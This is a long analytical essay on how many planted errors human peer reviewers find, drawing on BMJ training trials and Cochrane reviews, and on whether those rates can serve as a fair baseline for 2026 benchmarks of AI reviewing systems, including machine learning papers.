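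Schroter and colleagues invited one group of reviewers to a full-day workshop on what BMJ editors want from a review and how to assess a randomised controlled trial. Participants took home written instructions and a CD-ROM. A second group received a self-taught package based on the same materials, and the control group received nothing. Of the package recipients who returned paper 2, 86% said they had done all five exercises.

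The groups had started level on paper 1, before the training.

| Group | Major errors found in paper 2 (of 9) | Major errors found in paper 3 (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-taught package | 3.14 (35%) | 3.37 (37%) |
| Workshop | 2.96 (33%) | 3.18 (35%) |
| Control | 2.13 (24%) | 2.71 (30%) |

On paper 2, the self-taught group found 1.00 more errors than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.37), and the workshop group found 0.83 more (0.47 to 1.19). The self-taught group therefore found almost 50% more errors than the control group, a gain of 11 percentage points in the detection rate, which is large for anyone using that rate as a baseline. Schroter and colleagues call the effect of training on error detection slight, and for an editor it may be, since trained reviewers still missed about two thirds of the major errors.

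More reviewers dropped out of the self-taught group before paper 2. Schroter and colleagues suggest that some had not used the package and so ignored the request for a second review, which would have left the keener reviewers in the group. This probably can't explain the whole gain. If a third of the 522 reviewers of paper 1 were in the self-taught group, that makes 174, of whom 120 returned paper 2. Even if the other 54 would have found no errors at all, the group's average would have been

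**(120 × 3.14 + 54 × 0) / 174 = 2.17 errors**

which is still slightly above the control group's 2.13. Dropout may, however, explain why a package in the post seemed to work better than a day with the journal's editors.

### Whether the benefit faded

By paper 3, about six months later, the gaps had narrowed to 0.66 and 0.47 errors. They were no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the reviewers' results on paper 1 and for the number of comparisons.

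The trained reviewers found about 0.2 more errors in paper 3 than in paper 2, while the control group found 0.58 more. Practice may have helped the control group catch up. The narrowing could also be chance, because both gaps on paper 3 are at the lower ends of the confidence intervals for paper 2. By paper 3 the benefit was too small to distinguish reliably from zero, but the trial doesn't show that it had disappeared.

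### What the training changed

Trained reviewers were also more likely to correctly recommend rejection. On paper 2, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group did so, compared with 76% of the control group. On paper 3, the figures were 91% for the self-taught group and 74% for the control group, although the self-taught group's lead in errors found had shrunk by a third.

The training may have made reviewers stricter as well as better informed. All three test papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer who had only become stricter would have looked more accurate.

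The trained reviewers found the extra errors without spending noticeably more time than the others, and all three groups spent less time on paper 3 than on the first two. Training may have helped reviewers recognise errors they would previously have read past. But they also learned from it what editors wanted reported, so some of the gain may be errors they would have noticed anyway and left out of their reports.

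The training also closely matched the test, since reviewers learned to assess randomised trials and then received reports of randomised trials with methodological errors. The same workshop would probably help reviewers of laboratory research or economic models less.

### The Cochrane review

Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* covers ten randomised trials found in a search in April 2022, eight with journal reviewers and two with grant reviewers. Trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of nine errors, and untrained reviewers found 2.7. The difference of 0.55 errors (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90) is a gain of six percentage points in the detection rate, with a plausible range of two to ten.

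Only one of the ten trials contributed to Cochrane's estimate. The estimate is based on 418 reviewers, the same number as reviewed paper 3 in the BMJ trial, and the averages also match those for that paper. It is evidently the BMJ result with the two training groups combined, so it does not independently confirm that training works. Cochrane concludes that training slightly improves error detection, whereas the BMJ team found no significant difference on the same paper. The conclusions differ because combining the groups makes one larger comparison and the BMJ team applied stricter adjustments. Training probably had a small benefit that lasted for more than six months.

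Cochrane rates the certainty of this evidence as low, meaning the true effect may differ substantially from the estimate. Most of the ten trials were small, and many lacked important information.

The other trials mostly measured outcomes other than error detection, such as editors' ratings of reviews. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials of workshops, self-taught training, mentoring and feedback, and found no effect on those ratings, though the results varied widely. This doesn't rule out an effect on error detection. In the BMJ trial, the workshop group found 39% more errors than the control group on paper 2, but its reviews scored only 0.16 points higher on the five-point quality scale.

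### Checklist reminders

Journals could also remind reviewers what to look for, which costs almost nothing. Cochrane found two trials, with 421 manuscripts in total, in which journals emailed reviewers reminders to check the items on a reporting checklist. The reminders raised the share of items that manuscripts reported adequately by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.06). Cochrane has moderate certainty in this result, which is more than it has in its result on training.

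But the trials measured whether the manuscripts improved. For a reminder to improve a manuscript, the reviewer has to read the email, go through the checklist and report what is missing, and then the authors have to add it. The trials show that sending reminders achieves little, but they leave open whether a reviewer who works through a checklist finds more than one who doesn't.

The study of 119 trial reports suggests that a reviewer with a checklist finds much more. Early-career reviewers judged each of the nine areas of reporting with an online tool based on the CONSORT standard. Measured against the verdicts of two experienced assessors, they identified far more of the inadequately reported areas than the journals' usual reviewers did, but also raised more false alarms. The tool may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups consisted of different people. The errors were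 also natural omissions, not planted ones, and a checklist should help most with omissions.

### Mentoring residents for a year

The longest training programme to use planted errors was for neurology residents. In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, 78 residents at nine American training programmes received five manuscripts over about a year, each with ten planted errors. Two manuscripts described randomised trials, and the others were a review, a study of a diagnostic test and an observational study. The researchers randomly assigned half the residents a mentor, a local faculty member who was supposed to discuss each of their first four reviews with them. All the residents received a textbook and tips on reviewing.

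The researchers did not report how many of the 50 planted errors anyone found, so the trial does not show whether mentored residents found more of them as the year went on. The main outcome was a test of statistics and epidemiology, on which the average score fell from 66% to 55%. It fell by 8.5 percentage points in the mentored group and 13.9 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second test used different questions and may have been harder. The quality of the final reviews did not differ significantly between the groups.

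Mentoring may have had little chance to work. Only 44 residents reviewed the last manuscript, and those who answered a question about mentoring had met their mentor an average of 2.8 times, not the intended four. Most residents who missed a review blamed their busy schedules.

Mentored residents nevertheless rated the improvement in their understanding of research methods higher, at 3.69 out of 5, compared with 2.61 in the other group. At the BMJ, about four in five reviewers in each training group expected to write better reviews. These opinions are poor evidence that training works, because the residents' scores and reviews showed no such improvement.

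### Reviewers with AI help

No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted how many planted errors people found when they reviewed with a checklist or AI help. Clanuwat counted the planted errors that AI systems found by themselves, but assessed the benefit to human researchers through a user study, in which the researchers considered the system helpful.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of AI use by reviewers, held at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received over 24,000 papers in 2026. The trial compared a ban on language models with a policy that allowed limited use. The policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions, though reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer when limited use was allowed. Reviewers under the permissive policy could use a model to understand a paper or polish their writing,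 but could not ask it for the paper's weaknesses, so the trial did not test whether AI helps reviewers find errors. In a survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model anyway.

Other studies allow reviewers more help but rate their reviews as a whole. In *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*, Livaudais and Iourovitski report average ratings of 4.2 out of 5 for people working with their company's tool and 3.3 for people working alone. NeurIPS (2026), another large machine learning conference, planned to compare unassisted reviews with reviews written using two forms of AI assistance, and to have the senior reviewers who oversee each paper judge the results. Its description of the experiment doesn't mention planted errors.

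*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes a study in which fifty students first submit their own review, then either receive AI feedback or continue alone for the same length of time. Equal time matters because, in many such comparisons, people with AI feedback may simply spend longer on the paper. If the manuscripts contained planted errors, the study would show how many more a reviewer finds because of the AI.

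The closest completed trial used naturally occurring errors in computer code. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team received a published social science study with its data and code, and had up to seven hours to reproduce some of the results, search for coding errors and propose further checks.

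| Team | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| People assisted by ChatGPT | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| ChatGPT leading, with little human oversight | 0.23 | 0.69 |

Teams with an AI assistant found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without one. They found slightly more minor errors, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers found no evidence that either kind of AI team raised more false alarms, so the AI teams' main problem was overlooking errors.

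These numbers aren't detection rates, and checking code is a different job from reviewing a manuscript. The teams also worked in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were far weaker than today's models. A team that relied too much on GPT-4 would have missed what GPT-4 missed, but relying too much on a better system might do much less harm. Still, the result shows that an AI assistant doesn't automatically help people find more errors, so we can't assume that a reviewer using AI will find everything that the reviewer or the AI would find alone.

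### Long training, paid time and an instruction to search

Schroter and colleagues suggest testing training that is longer than a one-day workshop but shorter than a year of postgraduate study. They cite observational research that links longer training in epidemiology and statistics to better reviews. In *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, Callaham and Tercier (2007) studied 306 reviewers for a specialty journal and found that formal training in statistics or critical appraisal did not predict higher ratings from editors. Neither result shows whether long training helps reviewers find errors, since people who choose such training may differ from those who don't, and editors' ratings reflect much besides error detection.

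Nobody has tested paid time in a planted-error experiment either. Brodeur and colleagues gave their teams most of a working day, but every team had the same time limit and nobody was paid, so the trial can't show how the extra hours affected error detection.

Reviewers might also find more errors if searching for them were their only task. *FLAWS* (2025), which tests how well AI systems locate errors in papers, cites evidence that people assess each criterion less well when they judge several at once, as ordinary reviewers do. But Cole and colleagues told their readers to look only for discrepancies, and many did something else. That study had no group without the instruction, so the instruction's effect is unknown.

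An instruction would be the easiest of these ideas to test. A journal could send the same test paper to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers and add a sentence to one group's letter asking them to report every error they can find. If the number of errors found varied as much as it did for paper 1 in the BMJ trial, 57 reviews per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of one more error out of nine, which is about the gain from the self-taught package on paper 2.

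## The rates as a human baseline for AI

In tests from 2026, the best AI systems found 70% to 80% of the errors planted in research papers. BMJ reviewers found about 30%, but in a different experiment with different papers, so the two percentages don't show that AI is more than twice as good as people at finding errors.

### What the comparison assumes

Written out in full, the argument has two measurements and five assumptions:

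1. BMJ reviewers reported about 30% of the major errors in three test papers.
2. An AI system reported a larger share, say 70%, of the errors in some other test papers.
3. The two sets of errors were equally hard to find.
4. The reviewers and the AI system had the same task and instructions.
5. The same rules decided whether a report counted as mentioning an error.
6. The AI system did not raise many more false alarms than the reviewers.
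7. The BMJ's reviewers were typical of the people in the claim "AI beats human reviewers".

If any of the assumptions is wrong, the AI system may still be better than the reviewers, but the two percentages don't show it.

### How a comparison became a finding

In an early comparison of this kind, *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) wrote 13 short computer science papers, planted one error in each, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to check whether the claims were correct. GPT-4 found 7 of the 13 errors (54%), a rate they call comparable to that of human peer reviewers. They did not test any humans, and instead cite the BMJ and *Annals* experiments, in which reviewers assessed reports of clinical trials.

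The 54% also combines several reviews. Liu and Shah tried three prompts (the instructions given to a model), collected three responses to each, and counted an error as found if any of the nine responses identified it. Individually, 45 of the 117 responses (38%) identified the error. With the simplest prompt the rate was 33%, which happens to be close to the BMJ's figure.

Two years later, Lee, Lee and Yoo (2025) presented the comparison as a finding. In their review article for medical journals, *The role of large language models in the peer-review process*, they write that Liu and Shah found GPT-4 to be "performing comparably to human reviewers". Anyone who reads only the review article would assume that people and GPT-4 had looked for the same errors.

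Other papers use the human figures more cautiously. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites the figure of three errors in nine as a reason to explore AI assistance, then tests how three models score published trials against the CONSORT checklist. *FLAWS* gives no human percentage, but cites a 2022 survey by Shah for the statement that expert reviewers may miss major errors and still recommend acceptance. Both papers rely only on the claim that reviewers miss many serious errors, which the journal experiments support well.

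### Four tests from 2026

Four recent studies provide most of the evidence on AI. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* used 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference.

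| Study | Lowest detection rate | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 30% (Reviewer3) | 71% (GPT-5.5) |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, astrophysics | 1% (OpenReviewer-8B) | 71% (Skepthical) |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, machine learning | 2% (OpenReviewer-8B) | 81% (GPT-5.5) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 12% ('coarse with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) | 72% (OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5) |
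| Alharbi | 12% (two models, ordinary prompt) | 22% (same models, prompt asking for checks) |

GPT-5.5 is a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Most of the other systems in the table are reviewing tools. OpenAIReview, from a university laboratory in Chicago, has a model read the paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary. Skepthical combines models from three companies with programs that check calculations and retrieve the cited papers.

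None of the four studies asked people to find the same errors as the AI. If the BMJ's 30% were a valid baseline for all of them, Litvak's study would show that AI is far better than human reviewers, and Alharbi's would show that it is worse. Part of the difference is due to the models. Alharbi tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, two older models that anyone can download and that are much weaker than GPT-5.5. The newest models in any of the four studies are GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which Litvak ran in June 2026. Opus 5.5 came later, and the news site N+1 reports a rate of 99% for it, so the rates in the table probably understate what current systems can find.

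### Hard for people, hard for AI

In its pilot, the BMJ team removed some of the hardest errors, which probably raised the reviewers' detection rate. AI researchers tend to remove easy errors instead. Litvak, for example, discarded a first set because the models found them too easily, and replaced it with subtler errors, many of which involved deleting text. Both choices favour the human reviewers, so they can't explain why the best AI systems have higher detection rates.

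*FLAWS* gives an idea of how much this filtering matters. Its researchers had GPT-5 write errors into machine learning papers, asked a fresh copy of the model to find them, and threw out the ones it found, which were 726 of 1,358, or 53%. GPT-5 found only 31% of a sample of the remaining errors. The conditions differed slightly, because in the filtering step GPT-5 was told that one of the paper's claims had been deliberately broken. The best overall result in *FLAWS* was 39%, also by GPT-5, but this does not show that the model is slightly better than a BMJ reviewer.

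The source of the errors may push the rates the other way. An expert in health services research wrote the BMJ's errors, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had one language model write theirs and another filter them. They warn that such errors may resemble the mistakes that language models are good at noticing. They also checked 40 of the errors by hand and judged 33 to be valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. If those proportions hold for the full set, the best system could have found anywhere from 66% of the valid errors, if it also reported all the others, to 87%, if it reported none of the others.

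A deeper problem is that people and AI systems find different errors difficult. About half of the BMJ's reviewers reported the biased randomisation in paper 1, but Cole and colleagues' readers missed nearly all the discrepancies in the heart-failure report, many of which could be found by arithmetic alone. AI systems are often good at arithmetic. In the astrophysics papers, Claude Code, an Anthropic system that can write and run its own programs, found 91% of the numerical errors when it had detailed instructions. It found only 27% of the citation errors, such as attributing a result to a paper that reports something else.

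A researcher who planted only numerical errors would therefore conclude that Claude Code is excellent, and one who planted only citation errors would conclude that it is poor. No adjustment for difficulty can fix this, because how hard an error is to find differs between people and each AI system. A fair comparison requires testing both on the same set of errors.

Omissions may be hard for both human reviewers and AI. They were the only errors that every system in Litvak's study missed. In one case, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration (recording a study's plan before running it) and about whether the paper reported every measure. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about the missing statements. That may be right, but human reviewers also miss most omissions that occur naturally.

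### How much the instructions change

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* gave each of three models two prompts. One was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the other was 978 lines explaining what to check. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, received similar prompts.

| System | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed |
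|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |

The detailed prompt more than doubled Claude Code's rate on both sets of papers. In the astrophysics runs, it led Claude Code to write and run 21 short programs to check the papers' numbers. With the one-sentence prompt, Claude Code read each paper and wrote its report without running any programs.

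BMJ reviewers received the journal's standard guidance and a request for a review, so the one-sentence prompt is the fairer comparison. With that prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro found far less than the reviewers' 30% of the errors. It found more than 30% with the detailed prompt, so whether it outperforms the reviewers depends on the prompt. GPT-5.5 found over 60% with the one-sentence prompt, so detailed instructions can't explain its lead.

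A much shorter addition also helps. Alharbi's two models found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary prompt. They found 22.2% after Alharbi added an instruction to verify the paper's claims by comparing numbers in the abstract with the results and tables, and descriptions of figures with the figures themselves. Many of the planted errors were contradictions of these kinds, so the instruction partly showed the models where to look. Nobody knows how much the same instruction would help human reviewers. If it raised their rate in the same proportion, the BMJ's untrained reviewers would have found about 50% of the major errors instead of 27%.

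Human reviewers also write about things that a planted-error test doesn't count. Nguyen and colleagues compared the comments of three AI systems with the official human reviews of 70 machine learning papers. People wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as whether its idea was new. The AI systems wrote most of the comments on specific claims, experiments and equations, where experimenters plant errors. Even the subtle errors in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* include typos, which many human reviewers would notice and leave to a copy editor.

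### What counts as finding an error

At the BMJ, two people read every review and decided which planted errors it mentioned. In the AI studies, language models make most of these decisions, and the rules for giving credit differ between studies. Alharbi's judge gave credit only if a review identified both where the error was and what was wrong, with a supporting quotation. Nguyen and colleagues required a comment to quote the altered passage, and then had a model rate whether its explanation matched the planted error. *FLAWS* let a model list up to ten passages and gave credit if any of them overlapped with text affected by the error, so a model could score without explaining the mistake.

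These automatic judges seem fairly reliable at applying their own rules. Alharbi rechecked 63 verdicts and agreed with 92% of them, and in *FLAWS* the automatic scores closely matched human judgements. Litvak checked only a few cases by hand. But a judge can apply a lenient rule consistently, so this agreement doesn't show that the BMJ's raters would have given the same marks.

The detection rate also depends on which text is scored. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers with one planted error each, and counted an error as found only if the review listed it among the paper's weaknesses. The best system found 27%. Its working notes included some errors that its final reviews left out, so AI systems, like people, can detect an error and fail to report it. Scoring the notes would have raised the rate, but the BMJ's raters saw only finished reviews, so a comparison with people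 should score only the AI systems' final reviews.

Several of the highest AI figures are panel rates, which combine the errors found by more than one system or model. Litvak's systems together found 93 of the 100 errors, and six models running in OpenAIReview together found 83% of Nguyen and colleagues' errors. Three BMJ reviewers would together have found roughly 49% to 64% of the errors in paper 1, which is a better comparison for these results than the 30% that a single reviewer finds.

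### The cost of a high rate

In Litvak's study, GPT-5.5 found the most errors but also made a very large number of comments.

| System | Errors found (of 100) | Comments per paper | Comments for each error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (high reasoning) | 71 | 51 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5 (no reasoning) | 66 | 70 | 10.7 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 31 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (thinking) | 52 | 23 | 4.4 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 13 | 4.2 |

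The human reviews that Kim and colleagues studied contained about nine criticisms each. A report with 51 comments has many more chances to mention a planted error, but an editor has to read all of them. Nobody knows how many of the comments that weren't about planted errors were correct.

*FLAWS* shows that the detection rate depends strongly on how many guesses are counted. GPT-5 ranked the passages it suspected, and its top choice was right for 9% of the planted errors, while its top three covered 19% and its top ten 39%. Any comparison with people should therefore limit both sides to the same number of criticisms, or at least report how many each side made.

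*Auditing AI peer reviewers* provides the best evidence that high detection rates don't require many false alarms, because it also ran every system on copies without planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the criticisms of these clean copies were clearly false. GPT-5.5 with the detailed prompt found 81% of the planted errors, and it made 69 criticisms of the 15 clean machine learning papers, of which nine were clearly false, or fewer than one per paper.

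These figures leave out criticisms that the judges considered ambiguous, and most of the judges were AI systems. Criticisms of mathematics were much less reliable than the rest, with 30% clearly false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Even so, the overall rates are similar to those for human reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study, where 8% to 21% of criticisms were incorrect. It may therefore be reasonable to assume that some AI systems raise false alarms about as often as human reviewers do, although the BMJ experiments can't confirm this because they didn't count false alarms.

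A high detection rate doesn't always mean that a system's criticisms are sound. Kim and colleagues report that only 57.6% of OpenAIReview's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 95.5% for a tool they built. In a public trial of OpenAIReview, users voted against 283 comments, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute 109 of those votes to false alarms. But users voted on only 2.5% of the comments they saw, so the votes don't give a false-alarm rate.

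### Average reviewers and the best AI system

The BMJ's figure comes from reviewers for one general medical journal who read clinical trial reports about two decades ago. None of the four AI studies used clinical trial reports from a medical journal. A psychologist reviewing a psychology paper might find more or fewer than 30% of Litvak's planted errors, and there is no good way to guess which.

The usual comparison also sets the best AI system against the average person. In Litvak's study, the best of the 11 results was 71% and the average was 54%. The gap between the best and the average can also be large among people. In the study by Cole and colleagues, the best reader found about 14 times as many discrepancies as the average reader.

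A journal that wants to know what AI could do for it can still reasonably choose the best system. It can use the same system for every submission, whereas it can't know in advance which reviewer will do best on a given paper. But it has to choose the system before seeing the results. With only 100 errors, chance could move a score of 71 up or down by about nine points, so the system that scores highest in one test may not do so in the next. Litvak also warns against drawing conclusions from small differences.

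### What a fair comparison needs

Most of these assumptions become unnecessary if people and AI systems review the same test papers. Someone who isn't part of the comparison should write the errors, and the researchers shouldn't choose which errors to keep based on how either group did in a pilot. Both groups should get the same instructions, and ideally the researchers would run the test twice, once asking for an ordinary review and once asking for every error.

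Time is harder to equalise, because an AI system can finish a review in minutes. Litvak's runs of GPT-5.5 cost about $0.30 per paper. The sensible approach is to give people a stated time limit that resembles real reviewing, and to report what each side used. BMJ reviewers spent nearly two hours on a paper, so a 20-minute limit would make people look worse for reasons that have little to do with their ability.

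The raters should not know who wrote which review, but AI reviews are often easy to recognise. In Kim and colleagues' study, for example, each AI criticism consisted of a claim followed by quotations and comments. An assistant could therefore rewrite all the criticisms in a common format before the raters see them. The same raters should then judge the criticisms of a clean copy of each paper, to count false alarms by both human and AI reviewers.

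For a human baseline of this kind, 69 reviews of a paper are enough to estimate reviewers' average detection rate to within five percentage points, if reviewers vary as much as they did on paper 1 of the BMJ training trial. The baseline would need several papers, though, because detection rates differed even among the BMJ's own test papers.

According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, a report with a human baseline should state how many people were tested, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they had and how their test differed from the AI's. A paper that borrowed the BMJ's 30% could provide most of these details, but the differences it listed would include the manuscripts, the errors, the instructions and the scoring. Under the standard, a report without a human baseline should explain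 why it has none, which is more useful to a reader than a borrowed number.

Several studies meet some of the requirements. *AI as a peer reviewer* compared 41 AI reviews with 77 human reviews of the same 40 cardiology manuscripts. Raters who did not know which were which scored the AI reviews higher, with a total of 13.2 against 11.4 across seven aspects of quality. *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, by Alahdab, Franco and colleagues, reports early results from a similar study at the BMJ. An editor rated how well reviews identified strengths and weaknesses, giving AI reviews an average of 4.1 out of 5 and human reviews 2.7, but the study covers only five submissions so far. Neither study planted errors, and quality ratings are a poor substitute for counting the errors reviewers find, since the BMJ's reviewer training raised error detection much more than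 the ratings.

In a larger study by Kim and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. An AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that a given human reviewer had made, about the same as the 26% that another human raised, although the AI reviewers wrote half as many criticisms. The study had no list of known errors, so it doesn't show what share of the papers' faults the AI or human reviewers found.

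*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a study in which Gertz and colleagues put common errors into 200 radiology reports and compared how many GPT-4 and radiologists caught. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, GPT-4 caught 82.7%, and less senior radiologists caught 80.0%. GPT-4 would have appeared far better than people if its result had been compared with the BMJ's 30%, but its rate fell between those of the two groups of radiologists who checked the same reports.

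For research papers, the easiest test would be to run current AI systems on the BMJ's three test papers, with the journal's original guidance, and have people score the reports against the original list of errors. Hundreds of human results already exist for each paper. The main risk is that the models' training data included the published originals, or the BMJ team's account of which errors reviewers found.

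In a direct contest between people and AI, like the one Brian and colleagues held, both sides look for the same errors, which removes the biggest weakness of using the BMJ's figure as the human baseline. Li's objection that such a contest doesn't resemble ordinary reviewing would still apply even if the instructions, time and scoring were fair. An AI system that won would not necessarily write the more useful review.

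## How far the rates apply to machine learning research

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* planted 180 errors in machine learning papers but had only AI systems look for them, so a human figure for comparison has to come from elsewhere, usually from clinical trials.

Machine learning researchers write programs that learn a task from examples. A typical paper reports how well a new method handles examples it hasn't seen. These papers differ from those in the BMJ experiments in their errors, evidence and reviewers, and each difference could raise or lower the detection rate.

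### Settled and unsettled rules

BMJ reviewers most often reported biased randomisation, an error that breaks a rule most people who assess trials have learned. Machine learning has a few rules this firm, such as never testing a model on its training data, but many others are still in dispute.

*PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of human and AI reviews of machine learning papers, reproduces part of a review that criticises an experiment for using only three seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, so using three seeds meant running the experiment three times. The reviewer conceded that three had been standard in the field but thought it too few for any statistical confidence. Another reviewer could notice the same number and accept it, and experimenters who had planted it as an error would count that reviewer as having missed it.

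Disputed rules probably make the detection rate in machine learning lower than the BMJ's. Experimenters could avoid this by planting only errors that break undisputed rules, but their result would then apply only to those errors.

People also disagree about which errors are serious. For *To Err Is Human*, researchers checked 316 suspected mistakes that an AI system had flagged in 60 published papers, and confirmed 263 of them. The AI had labelled 76 of the confirmed mistakes as potentially substantive, meaning that they might affect the results or mislead a reader. The researchers gave 86 that label. Only 62 mistakes were on both lists, which left 38 of the 100 mistakes on either list in dispute. A machine learning version of the BMJ's rate for major errors would therefore depend heavily on who decided which errors were major, and could be higher or lower as a result.

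The errors are different too. The same AI system examined 2,500 published papers and classed 54% of the mistakes it found as errors in mathematics or formulas, whereas the BMJ team planted mainly errors of method. A reviewer can recognise an error of method from one sentence, but has to work through a derivation to find a faulty step. Reviewers therefore probably find a smaller share of the errors in machine learning papers, although nobody has measured how many mathematical errors they catch. The 2,500 papers can't provide that figure because they no longer contain the mistakes that reviewers caught before publication.

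### A leak that the paper may not reveal

BMJ reviewers had only a manuscript to read. Machine learning researchers often share their code and data as well, and some errors are visible only there.

Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches a program during training. Suppose researchers train a program to recognise pneumonia in 10,000 chest scans, four from each of 2,500 patients. They pick 8,000 scans at random for training and test the program on the other 2,000. Most of the patients in the test also appear in the training data, so the program can do well by recognising the patient instead of the disease.

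A test scan avoids the problem only if the patient's other three scans are also in the test set, which has a probability of about 0.2³, or 0.8%. If the program is right about 95% of scans from familiar patients and 80% of scans from new ones, the researchers will report an accuracy of about 95%, but a hospital that used the program on new patients would get about 80%.

Whether a reviewer can find the error depends on how the researchers described their work. In all three cases below, the code splits the data by scan.

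| What the researchers wrote | What someone reading only the paper can do |
|---|---|
| "We split the 10,000 scans at random. Each patient had four scans." | Recognise the error |
| "We split the data at random." | Suspect an error and ask about it |
| "We split the data by patient." | Nothing, because the text describes a sound experiment |

The BMJ team could not have planted a mismatch between text and code, like the one in the bottom row, because its reviewers had no code to check. Such mismatches do occur in real research. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a study by Baumgärtner and Gurevych in which the best AI models detected 46.7% of real discrepancies between papers and their code. That study does not show how many a person would detect.

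A reviewer who has the code can also run it, which nobody can do with a clinical trial. But running it unchanged would produce the same 95% accuracy and make the result look more trustworthy. To find the leak, the reviewer has to read the lines that split the data, look for patients who appear in both the training and test sets, or rerun the code with the data split by patient and see the accuracy fall to 80%.

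The effect of code on the detection rate depends on which errors the experimenters count. If they count only errors visible in the text, access to the code should help reviewers who use it, though it leaves them less time for the paper. If they also count errors visible only in the code, reviewers who read just the paper will have a lower rate. For example, if a third of the errors are visible only in the code and these reviewers find 30% of the rest, their overall rate is 20%. The share of errors in real machine learning projects that are visible only in the code is unknown.

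Reviewers sometimes suspect a leak that they can't confirm. Phan and colleagues describe a reviewer who thought that the data used to train an image generator probably overlapped with the data used to test it. Their scoring system compared this comment with related papers, found no evidence for or against it, and gave it a slightly negative score. Comparing the two datasets could have settled the question. Raters in a planted-error experiment would have to decide in advance whether a well-founded suspicion counts as finding the error, and excluding such suspicions would lower the rate.

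### Conference reviewers and colleagues

Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, which have to find reviewers for thousands of papers at once. Submissions to ICLR rose from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026, according to *To Err Is Human*. Phan and colleagues write that several conferences are making reviewing mandatory, with short deadlines, and that growing submission numbers make it harder to match papers to suitable reviewers.

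The BMJ's reviewers had volunteered, and those who later dropped out of the training trial had found fewer errors than those who continued. If less willing reviewers find fewer errors, compulsory reviewing would lower the rate. But the BMJ sent the same three papers to hundreds of people whatever their specialty, while conferences try to find reviewers who know the subject. Conference authors can usually also answer reviewers' questions before the decision, so a reviewer who asks how the scans were split may get a useful reply. Nobody has measured these effects, so we don't know whether conference reviewers would do better or worse than the BMJ's on equally hard errors.

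Recent conference reviews are also a poor source for a purely human rate. Phan and colleagues cite estimates that 17% to 21% of reviews at recent leading conferences involved help from a language model.

Colleagues who read a draft can ask for the code, run it and talk to the person who wrote it, so they should be better placed than outside reviewers to find errors that aren't visible in the text. But they may have helped to choose the method, or learned the same habits in the same laboratory, and so miss the same errors as the authors. None of the planted-error experiments at journals tested colleagues.

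### Choosing between two experiments

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested whether AI models can tell a sound machine learning experiment from a flawed one. They took experiments from 981 papers selected for prominent presentation at three leading conferences, and had a language model write up each experiment as a design of around 1,000 words. The model then made a copy of each design with one deliberate flaw, typically changing about 2% of the text. This produced 1,858 pairs.

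The most common flaw, in 20.5% of the pairs, was a confounded comparison, where the groups differ in something besides the method being tested. Only 2.8% of the pairs involved data leakage. Finding most of the flaws therefore required judging whether the experiment could still support its conclusion, and few flaws broke a rule as simple as keeping test data out of training.

The AI models received both designs and had to choose the sounder one. Each pair appeared twice, in opposite orders, and a model got credit only if it was right both times. Guessing would earn credit on 25% of pairs. Anthropic's Opus 5 earned credit on 77.9% of pairs. The older Opus 4.6 was right in 66% of individual presentations but earned credit on 43% of pairs, because its choice often depended on which design came first.

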